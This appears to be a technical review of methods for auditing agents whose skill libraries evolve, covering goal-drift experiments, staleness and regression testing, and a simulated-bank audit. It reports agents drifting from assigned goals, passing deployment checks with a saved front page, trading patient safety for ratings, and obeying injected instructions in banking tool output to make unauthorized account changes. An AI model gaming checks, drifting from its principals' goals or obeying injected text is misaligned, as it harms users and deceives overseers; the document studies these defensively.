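Running the test with both new and heavily used skills would show whether insensitivity grows with practice, as it does in rats. It might grow through use alone. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found evidence that repetition strengthens human habits independently of reward. In a library that ranks skills by how often the agent has used them, each use would similarly make the next more likely, even if the result had no value.

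Low sensitivity would be evidence of a habit rather than a new goal, because an agent that sends reports nobody wants may have no goal in sending them. To test whether the agent is pursuing a different goal, a developer has to block its usual way of reaching that goal. In the web-shop example, that means deleting the saved front page. If the agent then finds another way to make the front page load while the shop stays broken, a fixed routine no longer explains its behavior.

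### Measurements of goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, directly measured how well agents keep to an assigned goal. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt assigned a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and later messages contained arguments for a competing one, such as profit. The researchers measured *goal drift* as the drop in the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal, from an undisturbed run to one under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. A second score counted unsuitable stocks that the agent failed to sell.

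The researchers also looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a system adopts a mere means as a permanent goal. They told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step toward reducing emissions, and then to return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed more often by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

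The agents' past behavior seemed to affect drift more than the length of the conversation did. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced only the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests the models were continuing a pattern, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

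Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably in 30 steps of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift, and across all the tests only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Several models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

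In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt partway through and left the record of earlier work in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal, while the version that reasons before answering usually switched. How well a model generally obeyed the system prompt over a user's message did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, obeyed the system prompt fairly well but drifted in several of the other tests.

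A skill library also passes on a record of earlier conduct, sometimes from a weaker model, so an agent could plausibly inherit drift from it. But neither study used skills, and each run was a single continuous simulation. A long transcript full of trades probably influences an agent more than a one-page procedure does, but a skill can affect hundreds of later sessions. Preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

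### The case for and against speaking of goals

One reason to describe an agent as having goals is to predict what it will do. Shah and colleagues and Arike and colleagues both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a system as a rational agent with goals when doing so predicts its behavior well. For example, someone who sees the saved front page as just a faulty step will expect deleting it to end the problem, while someone who suspects that the agent aims to get the page to load will expect it to try other workarounds.

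The distinction also affects repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a system competently pursues the wrong goal, changes that usually improve generalization can be useless or harmful, because they may make the system pursue that goal more competently. Rewriting the front-page trick so that it never fails would be such a change.

An agent's goals are also hard to separate clearly from its skills, because a language-model agent usually receives its goal as text in the prompt. A skill such as "the deployment is complete when the front page loads" reaches the model in the same form. Agents can also report a change in their goals. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of a run what goal they were following, the agents that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong one.

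The main argument against the claim that a skill library can change an agent's goals is that a routine often explains the same behavior with fewer assumptions. The apparent goal may also last for only one request. If retrieval returns the front-page trick for one request and a proper repair procedure for the next, the agent's goal would have to change between them. And if "goal" means something the model represents internally, observing behavior is not enough to show that the agent has one. A library doesn't change the weights of a fixed base model, so deleting the library restores the model's earlier dispositions.

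That last point matters less to the people who use the agent, because they deal with the effective policy and not with the base model alone. They can reasonably say that a library has changed the agent's goal if the agent reaches the same unintended end by different means, in situations where it could have achieved the intended one. Shao and colleagues' agents come closest to this standard, since they sacrificed a patient's safety in one field and a company's money in another for the same high ratings. But their prompt had asked for those ratings, and each memory had specified the action that would earn them. For most other changes that libraries cause, it is enough to say that the agent has new means to the same end.

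## Auditing the skills themselves

A library is a set of files, so before running the agent on any test task, a developer can read them to see which steps a skill contains, which servers and programs it relies on, and how much it overlaps with other skills. If the software keeps a history of the files, the developer can also see how each skill got into the library. Reading the files can't establish what the agent will do, because that also depends on the base model and on retrieval, but it is quick enough to repeat after every update.

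### The record each skill needs

Li proposes seven fields for a skill record: when the skill applies, the procedure, when to stop, how other programs call it, how the system may edit it, which check admitted it, and which version it replaces. An audit also needs to know where the skill came from and what it depends on. For the "deploy to staging" page, the most useful entries might look like this:

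| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin | The session in which the web shop crashed for lack of a database column |
| Edits | Version 4 added a ten-minute wait after the database script |
| Evidence for acceptance | One deployment, which the agent itself reported as successful |
| Dependencies | The database script, the restart command, the server's address |
| Conditions of use | Only services whose databases the team owns |
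| Results | 90 successes in 100 uses, but one in eight since version 4 |

The last row follows *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system in which several agents share skills. It keeps separate counts for the skill's current version and its whole lifetime, along with up to ten recent error messages. Without a separate count for the current version, a lifetime record of 90 successes in 100 uses would hide the damage done by the latest edit.

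Ordinary version control would preserve only part of this. It would show that the update rule added the ten-minute wait on 3 March, and what the page looked like before. It wouldn't show that the wait came from a single afternoon when the database was slow, or that the agent later copied it into the "prepare a demo" page. If the team discovered in June that the model judging its deployments approves almost everything, it would want to recheck every edit that relied on that model's approval, but the history wouldn't distinguish them from edits that passed a real test. A developer could put all this in the commit messages, but only if the update rule saves it at the time.

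The evidence should also distinguish what the agent reported from what somebody verified. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) makes this distinction and points out that one successful run can't show that the skill caused the success. Ratchet's evidence log, which holds the result of every attempt, is a better basis for causal claims. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a "Skill-BOM", a list of the skill versions involved in a run that separates skills that were only installed from those the agent saw or activated. *SkillWiki* (2026) links skills to their sources, tools, validation records and earlier versions in a browsable graph.

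A system with a record like this can undo a bad edit automatically. Li describes one such system, PSN, which reverts a reorganization of its skills if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With only three tasks, one additional failure is enough to trigger a reversal, so PSN will also undo some good edits.

### Finding stale skills with SkillGuard

A skill's dependencies can go out of date even if nobody edits the skill library. A simple monitor could check every web address and version number in a skill, but many of them don't matter. For example, the release of version 2.2 of a package doesn't affect a skill that mentions version 2.1 only in a comment about a past test. But the skill will fail if its installation command requires version 2.1 and the publisher withdraws that version.

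*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a tool built around this distinction. The paper uses "skill drift" to mean staleness, not behavioral drift. SkillGuard first searches a skill for 15 kinds of text pattern, such as web addresses, version numbers and command-line options. A language model then adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the expected format of a reply, and labels each item as operational if the skill relies on it or incidental if it is only a comment, badge or example. This usually yields 15 to 40 items per skill, each with a type, a role, a value and the passage it came from. SkillGuard discards the incidental items before checking the rest. It reports a problem only when a change in the environment has a type compatible with an item's type and the value that changed matches the item's value.

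The researchers tested it on 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs the change makes the skill stale. A language model devised 174 of these changes, and the other 107 come from public package registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 pairs are controls: 49 contain no change, 300 change only the formatting, and 250 change a value that the skill doesn't depend on. When people rechecked 176 of the pairs, they corrected details in 14 but changed no verdict.

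SkillGuard's reports of known changes were all correct with each of the five language models tested. Its recall, the share of stale skills it found, ranged from 24% with Qwen3-235B to 76% with Qwen3.6-Plus. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so the true false-alarm rate for such cases is probably below 0.6%. A monitor that checked values without first sorting them by role had a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 40%.

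The 76% is less certain than the benchmark's size suggests. It appears to rest on 42 cases, of which SkillGuard found 32, and the confidence interval runs from 62% to 88%. Among them, SkillGuard found all eight changed addresses and version numbers but only three of five changes to a data format, which skills often describe in prose. The test also supplied the old and new values, which a developer seldom has in advance.

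SkillGuard had no such help in a study of 49 real skills. The researchers first determined which skills were stale, then had SkillGuard check the skills against live registries and web addresses.

| | Stale | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard reported a problem | 12 | 2 |
| SkillGuard reported nothing | 10 | 25 |

Its precision was 12/14, or 86%, and its recall was 12/22, or 55%. A report is therefore a good reason to open the skill, but the lack of one is only mildly reassuring, since 10 of the 35 skills without a report (29%) were stale, compared with 45% of all the skills. A later review reclassified both false alarms as real problems, but the researchers kept the lower figure for precision. This was sensible, because one of the two was a redirected documentation page, which the paper gives as an example of a change that may be harmless.

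Knowing which assumption failed also helps with repair. A language model told only that a skill was stale fixed 2 of 20 skills in one attempt. It fixed 25 of 32 when given the failed assumption from SkillGuard, and 12 of 20 when given a plain description of the change. The difference between those last two results could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the skill's text contained the new value and no longer contained the old one, which doesn't guarantee that the skill works.

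SkillGuard finds skills that have gone stale, but it doesn't detect changes in aim. When the agent learns to pass its deployment check with a saved copy of the front page, every address and command in the skill may still be valid. SkillGuard would have nothing to report because the environment hasn't changed.

### Checking how skills fit together

*SkillOps* also checks the connections between skills. It describes each skill by a typed contract with five parts: what must be true beforehand, the operation, its output, a check on that output, and known ways of failing. A graph links skills when one supplies another's input, when their data types match, when they duplicate each other, or when they reach the same goal in different ways. Suppose "export orders" produces a spreadsheet, and "weekly report" needs the orders in another format. The graph shows that the report depends on the export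 but their types don't match, so SkillOps inserts a converter. It can also add missing checks, merge duplicates, and repair or retire skills.

The graph lets SkillOps estimate risks that a skill inherits from others. It repeatedly updates each skill's risk score by the rule

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it depends on

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a report skill with a risk of 0.1 of its own that depends on an export skill with a score of 0.8 gets 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. A developer would then have a reason to check the report skill even if it had never failed. In the experiments, however, removing this rule lowered success by only half a point.

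With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps's own planner produced the correct sequence of actions for 79.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best competing planner. But in a separate test where both planners received the same structured task details, they tied at 79.5%. When neither received them, SkillOps led by 77.3% to 70.8%, a difference of 12 of the 185 tasks. The maintenance itself had smaller effects, with the success rates of seven other agents rising by 0 to 2.9 percentage points when they used the cleaned library instead of the original.

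The researchers planted defects in the larger test libraries, and some of these defects were unusually easy for SkillOps to detect. For example, the planted duplicates had new names but the same contents as the originals, and SkillOps looks for identical contents when it merges skills. An agent that writes the same procedure twice will usually word it differently, and the rule-based version of SkillOps can miss such duplicates, as its researchers acknowledge.

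### Testing when a skill applies

A skill's conditions of use can be wrong from the start. *Skill-V* tests them against records of past runs. It gives each skill a rubric, which states when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. A program checks each run against the rubrics that apply and compares the verdict with the actual outcome. A rubric may be too lenient if it passes a failed run, or too strict if it fails a successful one.

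One rubric for counting objects passed a run in which the agent had collected only one of the two objects it needed. The revised rubric counted distinct objects. Another rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. After a successful run contained such a pair, a revision raised the limit to three.

Skill-V accepts a revised rubric only if it does no worse than the old one on the stored runs by three measures: how often it disagrees with the outcome, how often it fails a successful run, and its average accuracy on successes and failures. It saves each accepted version with the reason for the change and the runs that prompted it. Without the test on stored runs, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse, and the agent solved 75.0% of ALFWorld tasks. With the test, it accepted ten revisions and solved 95.3%. None of the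 ten made a measure worse, but this is not extra evidence for the test, which rejects any revision that does.

The written conditions for when to use each skill mattered about as much. When Skill-V chose skills only by similarity of meaning, the agent solved 71.9% of tasks. Checking the conditions as well raised this to 89.1%, and adding a language model that rejected clearly unsuitable skills raised it to 95.3%. Skill-V trains its model together with the library, so these gains may partly reflect what the model learned under each method of choosing skills. With the trained model frozen, the agent solved 78.6% of tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one.

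Skill-V never deletes a skill. Its evidence test can also block a needed revision when the environment changes, because runs from the old environment may count against it. A developer who used Skill-V alongside SkillGuard would have to discard the runs that depended on an outdated assumption.

### Measuring specialization by compression

None of these tools measures how closely a library fits old work. Program synthesis suggests a way to do this, although what follows is an inference from that research and not a published audit method. The developer collects three sets of solutions: to the old tasks that produced the library, to recent tasks, and to held-out tasks that the agent may face but that played no part in building the library. An agent without the library should write the recent and held-out solutions, since one that has the library will tend to write solutions that suit it. The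 developer expands any skill calls into primitives, then rewrites each set as briefly as possible with the frozen library and calculates

compression = bits without the library / bits with the library

The size of the library itself can stay out of the calculation because it is the same for all three sets.

Suppose the language has 16 equally likely primitives, so each node of a program takes 4 bits. The library adds 16 skills, which makes 32 equally likely functions, so each node now takes 5 bits. Each set starts with 1,000 nodes, or 4,000 bits.

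| Solutions | Nodes after rewriting | Bits after rewriting | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
| Recent | 500 | 2,500 | 1.60 |
| Held-out | 900 | 4,500 | 0.89 |

The library halves the length of the old solutions but makes the held-out ones longer. A node count would not show this, because the held-out programs shrank from 1,000 nodes to 900. The drop from 2.00 to 1.60 suggests that the agent's recent work has begun to move away from what the library covers.

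A low figure for the held-out tasks could also mean that their solutions have little in common. To find out, the developer can build a new library from half of the held-out solutions and use it to compress the other half. If that library reaches 1.5, the tasks share structure that the agent's library lacks. If it also stays near 0.9, no library would help much. The measure shows where the library is specialized, but whether that is worth correcting depends on the agent's future tasks.

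The measure suits code because a tool can rewrite a program exactly, and tests can confirm that the new version gives the same results. Written skills have no comparable rule. If a skill begins with "check the logs carefully" and the agent glanced at a log during a run, it is unclear whether the run "contains" that skill. A language model could decide, but the result would depend on the model and the wording of the skill. The measure would also give no credit for warnings, because they don't shorten anything.

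### Errors that an audit can miss

Descriptions of code skills can be wrong, as LILO's generated documentation sometimes was, so an auditor who reads only the descriptions may be misled. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 contradictions between a skill's documents, code and environment. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. In one charting skill, for example, the instructions require sorting the data first, but the example code doesn't sort it. *SkillSpec* (2026) looks for such errors by writing out what a skill's stated purpose requires of each operation and comparing this with what the instructions or code do.

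The number of contradictions is a poor guide to how much harm they will do, because some models handle them better than others. Fan, Wang and colleagues built 49 tasks in which a contradiction was likely to matter, then repaired the contradiction while changing as little else as possible. The average share of checks passed rose from 74% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only from 87% to 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models read the skills in nearly every run, but Haiku followed the error and failed as a result in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek more often detected the problem and worked around it. A contradiction that one model handles well can therefore start to cause failures when a company switches to another model.

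Skills that each pass inspection can still be harmful in combination. If one skill reads private files and another sends data to outside servers, an agent with both can leak the files, which neither skill allows alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked all 211,575 pairs of 651 public skills that had each passed a scan. The scanner flagged 22% of the pairs, and a human review of a sample suggested that about 18% of the individual warnings were real risks. Whether a risk leads to harm depends heavily on the model. When the researchers repeated the same harmful request with different skills installed, the model complied most often with no skills at all. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a stronger effect from combining skills. In its tests, harmful outcomes were almost absent with single skills but occurred about a third of the time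 with two together. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since a library of 50 skills has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

Many audits use a language model to review the skills, often the same one that wrote them. SafeEvolve's critic, for instance, is a model call. A model may miss the same mistakes when reviewing that it made when writing. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. This doesn't prove that independence made the difference, because two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The records of the same-model reviews were also incomplete.

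Reviewers can also be biased. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favor their own outputs even when they judge by a fixed list of criteria, and that this bias grew with output length on a medical and a coding benchmark. A second model is not a fully independent reviewer. Song reports that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both reviewers assume that every team owns the database it deploys to, neither will notice that the "deploy to staging" page omits the ownership check.

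## Testing behavior across library versions

An update to the library can change what the agent does even if none of the files contains an error. A developer can check for this by running the agent on the same tasks with different versions of the library.

### The basic comparison

The test needs at least three versions of the agent: one with no library, one with an old library and one with the current one. The base model, its settings, the tools, the tasks and the grading stay the same. Each task starts in a new session with a fresh copy of the environment, and the developer freezes the library so that the agent can't learn from the test. For example, the agent might solve 60% of the tasks with no library, 80% with the old one and 75% with the current one.

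| Comparison | Difference (points) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old library against none | +20 | What the library used to contribute |
| Current library against old | −5 | The effect of the updates since then |
| Current library against none | +15 | Whether the library is still worth having |

A developer who compared the current library only with no library would see a substantial gain and miss the decline from the older version. To isolate the effect of the updates, the developer has to rerun the old library under today's conditions, because the model or the environment may have changed since the original test.

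Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that runs each test in a clean context and compares two versions of a skill, or performance with and without the skill. A model judges the results without being told which setup produced them. NVIDIA has a similar tool that runs each test case with and without a skill in separate sandboxes. Both tools focus on one skill at a time, so a developer would need further tests to see how the skills in a library interfere with each other.

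It is also important to run one version twice, because results can change even when the version doesn't. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* examined 42 tasks that an agent had solved at every attempt. After accepted updates, the agent no longer solved 9.5% of these tasks every time. In reruns of an unchanged version, the figure was 25.9%. The updates probably did better partly because the system had selected them for good scores on such tasks. In the same experiments, one run accepted two updates despite apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points on a small test, but neither update did any harm on a separate set of tasks.

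Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a rerun a null test because the true difference is zero. He also recommends that researchers who find no change report how large a change they could have missed. Kaplan studied models altered by further training, not by skill libraries, but one of his results matters here too. When allowed to reason before answering, a model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful gave about as many self-interested answers as a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. A developer should therefore test an agent at every reasoning setting it uses in deployment.

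### Self-Regression-Test

Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, built regression tests into the update process. Their method, SRT, gives each skill its own tests and runs them whenever the update rule proposes to change that skill. It keeps records of up to 64 past tasks in which the agent retrieved the skill, including failures. A language model turns these records into eight tests of three kinds. For the "deploy to staging" page, they might look like this:

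- An *outcome test* checks the result, for example that the shop accepts a test order.
- A *trace test* checks the steps, for example that the agent runs the database script before it restarts the server.
- A *negative test* forbids something that went wrong before, such as running the script on another team's database.

Where possible, SRT uses a program to decide whether a test has passed. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote of five language-model judgments. Each test also has a "critical" or "warning" label.

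SRT runs the proposed version on the test inputs and then does one of three things:

1. If every test passes, it accepts the new version.
2. If more than half of the tests are critical failures, it rejects the new version and keeps the old one.
3. In all other cases, it sends the failures back to the model that proposed the change, which revises the skill. The revised skill then faces the same tests. After three unsuccessful repairs, SRT keeps the old version.

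The labels affect only whether the model gets a chance to repair a failure, so even one failed warning blocks an update if the model can't repair it.

Trace tests can catch damage that doesn't show in the final answers. In one example, a search skill removes duplicate passages and then ranks the rest. An update improves the ranking method but no longer removes duplicates. The answers stay the same when there are no duplicates, so the outcome tests pass. A trace test fails because the removal step is missing, and the first repair restores that step and keeps the better ranking.

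A merged skill has to pass the tests of both originals. When the update rule deletes a skill, the remaining library has to pass the deleted skill's tests. New skills, which made up 18% of the proposals, have no history and enter the library untested. This is a serious gap, because a new skill can start handling requests that previously went to an old one, as happened in *Skill++*.

#### Results

Yi and colleagues tested SRT with four update methods on three benchmarks, over 600 or 1,000 rounds. The agent ran on GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tests. In all 12 combinations, SRT raised accuracy on held-out old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. SRT cut average erosion from 13.9 points to 5.0. Without SRT, erosion was far larger than the few points lost in Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. It grew roughly in proportion to the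 number of rounds, so short experiments may understate the problem.

The researchers also compared SRT with a version that wrote new tests for every update. The table gives the results for one combination, with repair allowed in every row.

| Tests | Erosion (points) | New tasks solved (%) | Extra time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept across versions | 7.3 | 60.9 | 14.0 |
| New for each update, same budget | 8.9 | 60.4 | 14.0 |
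| New for each update, larger budget | 7.1 | 60.8 | 23.1 |

With the same budget, the second version could write only four tests per update instead of eight. With a larger budget, it matched SRT, so the main advantage of keeping tests is that it saves computation. Tests should at least stay fixed while a model repairs a skill. Of the versions accepted after repair, 9% made the agent worse on old tasks when the tests stayed fixed, compared with 24% when the system rewrote the tests to suit each candidate.

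SRT rewrites its tests from recent records every 50 rounds. By the end of the run, the tests still covered 78% of the kinds of behavior they had covered at the start.

#### What the tests miss

In an audit of 600 updates, half of them harmful, SRT missed 11% of the harmful ones and blocked 8% of the others. It most often missed updates that narrowed a skill to the latest task, because eight tests may not cover any of the uses that the update excluded. SRT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 in this audit and 0.85 on 150 updates that agents had proposed in the main experiment.

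The researchers also replayed 204 changes that people had made to a public collection of skills. SRT would have rejected 16 of them, including 7 of the 23 that later needed a repair for damaging an old behavior. It would have accepted 12 of those 23 without flagging a problem.

SRT works less well when skills that share code change together or when faults cause irreversible actions. When two skills shared a helper function and changed in the same round, at least one broke in 29% of cases. An extra test of the shared function reduced this to 18%. In a separate test, SRT missed 47% of faults that caused an irreversible action, such as sending a message before checking it.

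Tests built from history can also preserve old mistakes. When Yi and colleagues recorded faulty results as successes, the tests blocked 31% of the correct repairs. Dropping tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%, but a deployed agent seldom has such an answer. If the records include the saved front page as a successful deployment, SRT may block attempts to remove that trick.

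### Why high coverage still permits erosion

Yi and colleagues derive a limit on how much damage an accepted update can do. They call an old task *covered* if it belongs to the same kind of behavior as at least one test input. Suppose 100 old tasks depend on a skill and its tests cover 71 of them. If passing the tests guaranteed that covered tasks still worked, an accepted update could break at most the other 29. In general,

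erosion ≤ 1 − coverage

Coverage in the experiments ranged from 0.71, when the tests never changed, to 0.89, when the system rewrote them after every update. One update of one skill can therefore cause at most 29 points of erosion in the first case and 11 in the second. A later update could add to this by breaking other tasks that the tests don't cover.

The guarantee doesn't hold in practice either. With coverage of 0.86, an average accepted update lowered the results on 4% of covered tasks and 18% of uncovered ones. Covered tasks were much safer individually, but there were so many of them that they accounted for 58% of the total erosion. If 4% of covered tasks can fail, the limit rises from 14 points to

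0.14 + 0.04 × 0.86 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 points. The measured erosion over the whole run was 7.3 points, well below this, because an update rarely breaks everything it could. The limit is most useful as a reminder that a skill can pass all of its tests and still lose abilities that nobody tested.

### The financial-agent audit

Tests of past behavior also do little to predict how an agent will respond to an attack. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested both in a simulated bank. They compared an agent without a library to agents that used three learning methods: SkillOpt, which edits a written skill; Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which saves workflows; and ReasoningBank, which saves short lessons.

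Li and Zhu wrote six variants of each of 15 kinds of task. The agent first attempted two variants of 11 kinds without a library, and all three methods learned from the resulting 22 records. SkillOpt used a third variant to check its edits. The researchers withheld the last three variants until every library was frozen. They ran the whole process three times, which gave 135 harmless test cases and about 400 attacked ones for each version of the agent. In the attacked cases, a banking tool returned text that contained an attacker's instructions.

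Before running any model, Li and Zhu tested the benchmark's 16 automatic checkers and found four faulty. One accepted every answer, and another accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong person. They repaired three of the faulty checkers and dropped the task that used the fourth.

The table gives percentages. The last row is a corrected version of AWM that they added after seeing the first results.

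| Library | Harmless tasks solved | Attack text seen | Attack succeeded when seen | Attack succeeded overall | Unauthorized account change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 82.0 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.3 |
| SkillOpt | 83.7 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9 | 80.2 | 59.1 | 47.4 | 59.5 |
| AWM, original | 31.9 | 29.9 | 65.3 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| AWM, corrected | 75.6 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 71.4 |

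SkillOpt raised the overall attack rate by just 3.4 points, which hides two larger changes in opposite directions. No attack succeeded unless the agent saw the text, so

overall rate = share that saw the text × success when seen

Multiplying the agent's rate of exposure to the attack text by its rate of obeying that text once exposed gives 0.820 × 0.605 ≈ 0.496 without a library and 0.943 × 0.562 ≈ 0.530 with SkillOpt. If the agent had obeyed the text as often as it did without a library, the greater exposure alone would have raised the result to 0.943 × 0.605 ≈ 0.571. The skills included sensible advice to inspect past transactions and files before acting, but attackers could leave instructions in those places.

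Unauthorized account changes rose by 10.2 points, three times as much as the attack rate did. In 62 attacked cases, the agent with SkillOpt changed an account without authorization but didn't do what the attacker had asked. Exposure and unauthorized changes rose in all three repetitions, while the overall attack rate rose in only two. ReasoningBank improved the agent's work without increasing its exposure, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily more exposed.

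SkillOpt's net gain on harmless tasks came from 23 improvements and 10 regressions. Runs without a library disagreed with each other in 10 of 135 comparisons, counting differences in both directions, so chance could explain about half of the regressions.

In the original AWM results, attacks succeeded less than half as often as without a library because the agent usually did nothing. Its saved workflows contained tags from another system, in which agents write their actions as text. In 380 of 540 runs, the agent wrote out an action in that format and never called a banking tool. After Li and Zhu deleted only the tags, the agent solved 75.6% of the harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time. An audit should therefore report completed work and actual tool calls next to any safety score.

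The audit covered one main model and a single round of learning, so it can't show how exposure changes over months. A second model was exposed to the attack text in every case even without a library, so its results can't show whether a library increases exposure.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between two versions. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size), it is

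n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

Suppose the old library solves 80% of tasks and the current one 75%. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the variance is the sum of the two separate variances:

0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475

n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Each version needs about 1,090 tasks.

A paired test gives both versions the same tasks and looks only at the changes. Let d be the share of tasks with a different outcome. Each task then contributes +1, 0 or −1, and the variance is

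d − difference²

If the outcome changes on 15% of tasks, with 10% lost and 5% gained, the variance is 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475, and the test needs about 463 tasks. If it changes on 10% with the same net loss, the test needs about 306. Pairing helps because some tasks are easy for both versions and others are too hard for both, so their outcomes often match. If the outcomes were unrelated, 35% of them would differ and the test would need 1,090 tasks again.

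Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out the model's randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness is usually a larger source of error than the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, running 198 tasks once per version can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points, and running each task ten times reduces this to 7.5. Running 1,980 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 4.2, so new tasks are better if the developer has them. The new tasks should also be unrelated to each other. On one reading benchmark, where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the real margin of error was three times what it would be if the questions were treated as unrelated.

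Such tests can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 463 tasks on two versions would cost roughly $4,600 to $13,900. He recommends stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. He also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell. This is better than recording a pass whenever a small test finds no significant difference.

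### Small losses that add up

Suppose each of 20 updates lowers the success rate by half a percentage point. A paired test with 463 tasks would flag any one of them only about 5% of the time. Detecting a drop that small reliably would take more than 30,000 tasks if 10% of outcomes changed. But together the updates lower the success rate by 10 points, and the developer can detect that by comparing the current library with the one from before all 20 updates. This comparison needs only about 110 tasks if 15% of outcomes changed.

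Medical regulators face the same problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied "bio-creep", a gradual decline through a series of individually approved changes. In their simulations, it often occurred under simple approval rules, including one that compared each version only with the latest approved one. Policies that controlled errors over the whole series greatly reduced it and still approved most of the useful changes. Comparing only with the first version isn't enough either, since an agent could lose everything it had gained since then and still pass. A developer should keep both the original library and the best later one for comparison.

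An update rule that accepts any improvement in a test score can accept changes that scored higher only by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small agents that rewrote their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them failed to help on separate tasks.

PACE, the proposed alternative, compares the old and new versions on the same tasks. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. A change that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, no matter when the test stops.

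That guarantee applies to each change separately, so 100 useless changes could still lead to five false acceptances on average. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers dividing a single error allowance among all updates. For 100 updates and a total risk of 5%, PACE would then require a score of 2,000, which takes at least 19 wins. This rule would also reject many small but real improvements.

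### A practical audit schedule

A team with a heavily used agent could combine these tests into the schedule below. Nobody has evaluated the schedule as a whole, and its sample sizes assume that 15% of outcomes change.

| When | What to test | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| After every update | File checks, saved tests for the changed skill and similar ones, and retrieval on a fixed list of requests | Broken procedures and skills that displace others |
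| Every week | 100 paired tasks with this week's library and last week's | A fall of about 10 points |
| Every month | 463 paired tasks with no library, the original, the best earlier version and the current one, plus a rerun of the current one | A fall of about 5 points |
| Every three months | New sealed tasks, attack texts, and the devaluation test for habits | Poor transfer, greater exposure and rigid routines |

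The team should also run the monthly test when the base model changes. If the team trained the model together with the skill library, it should add the CODA audit. Rare but important skills, such as restoring a backup, need their own tests because a random sample of tasks will seldom include them. The team should discard anything the agent saves during an audit so that test answers don't end up in the library.

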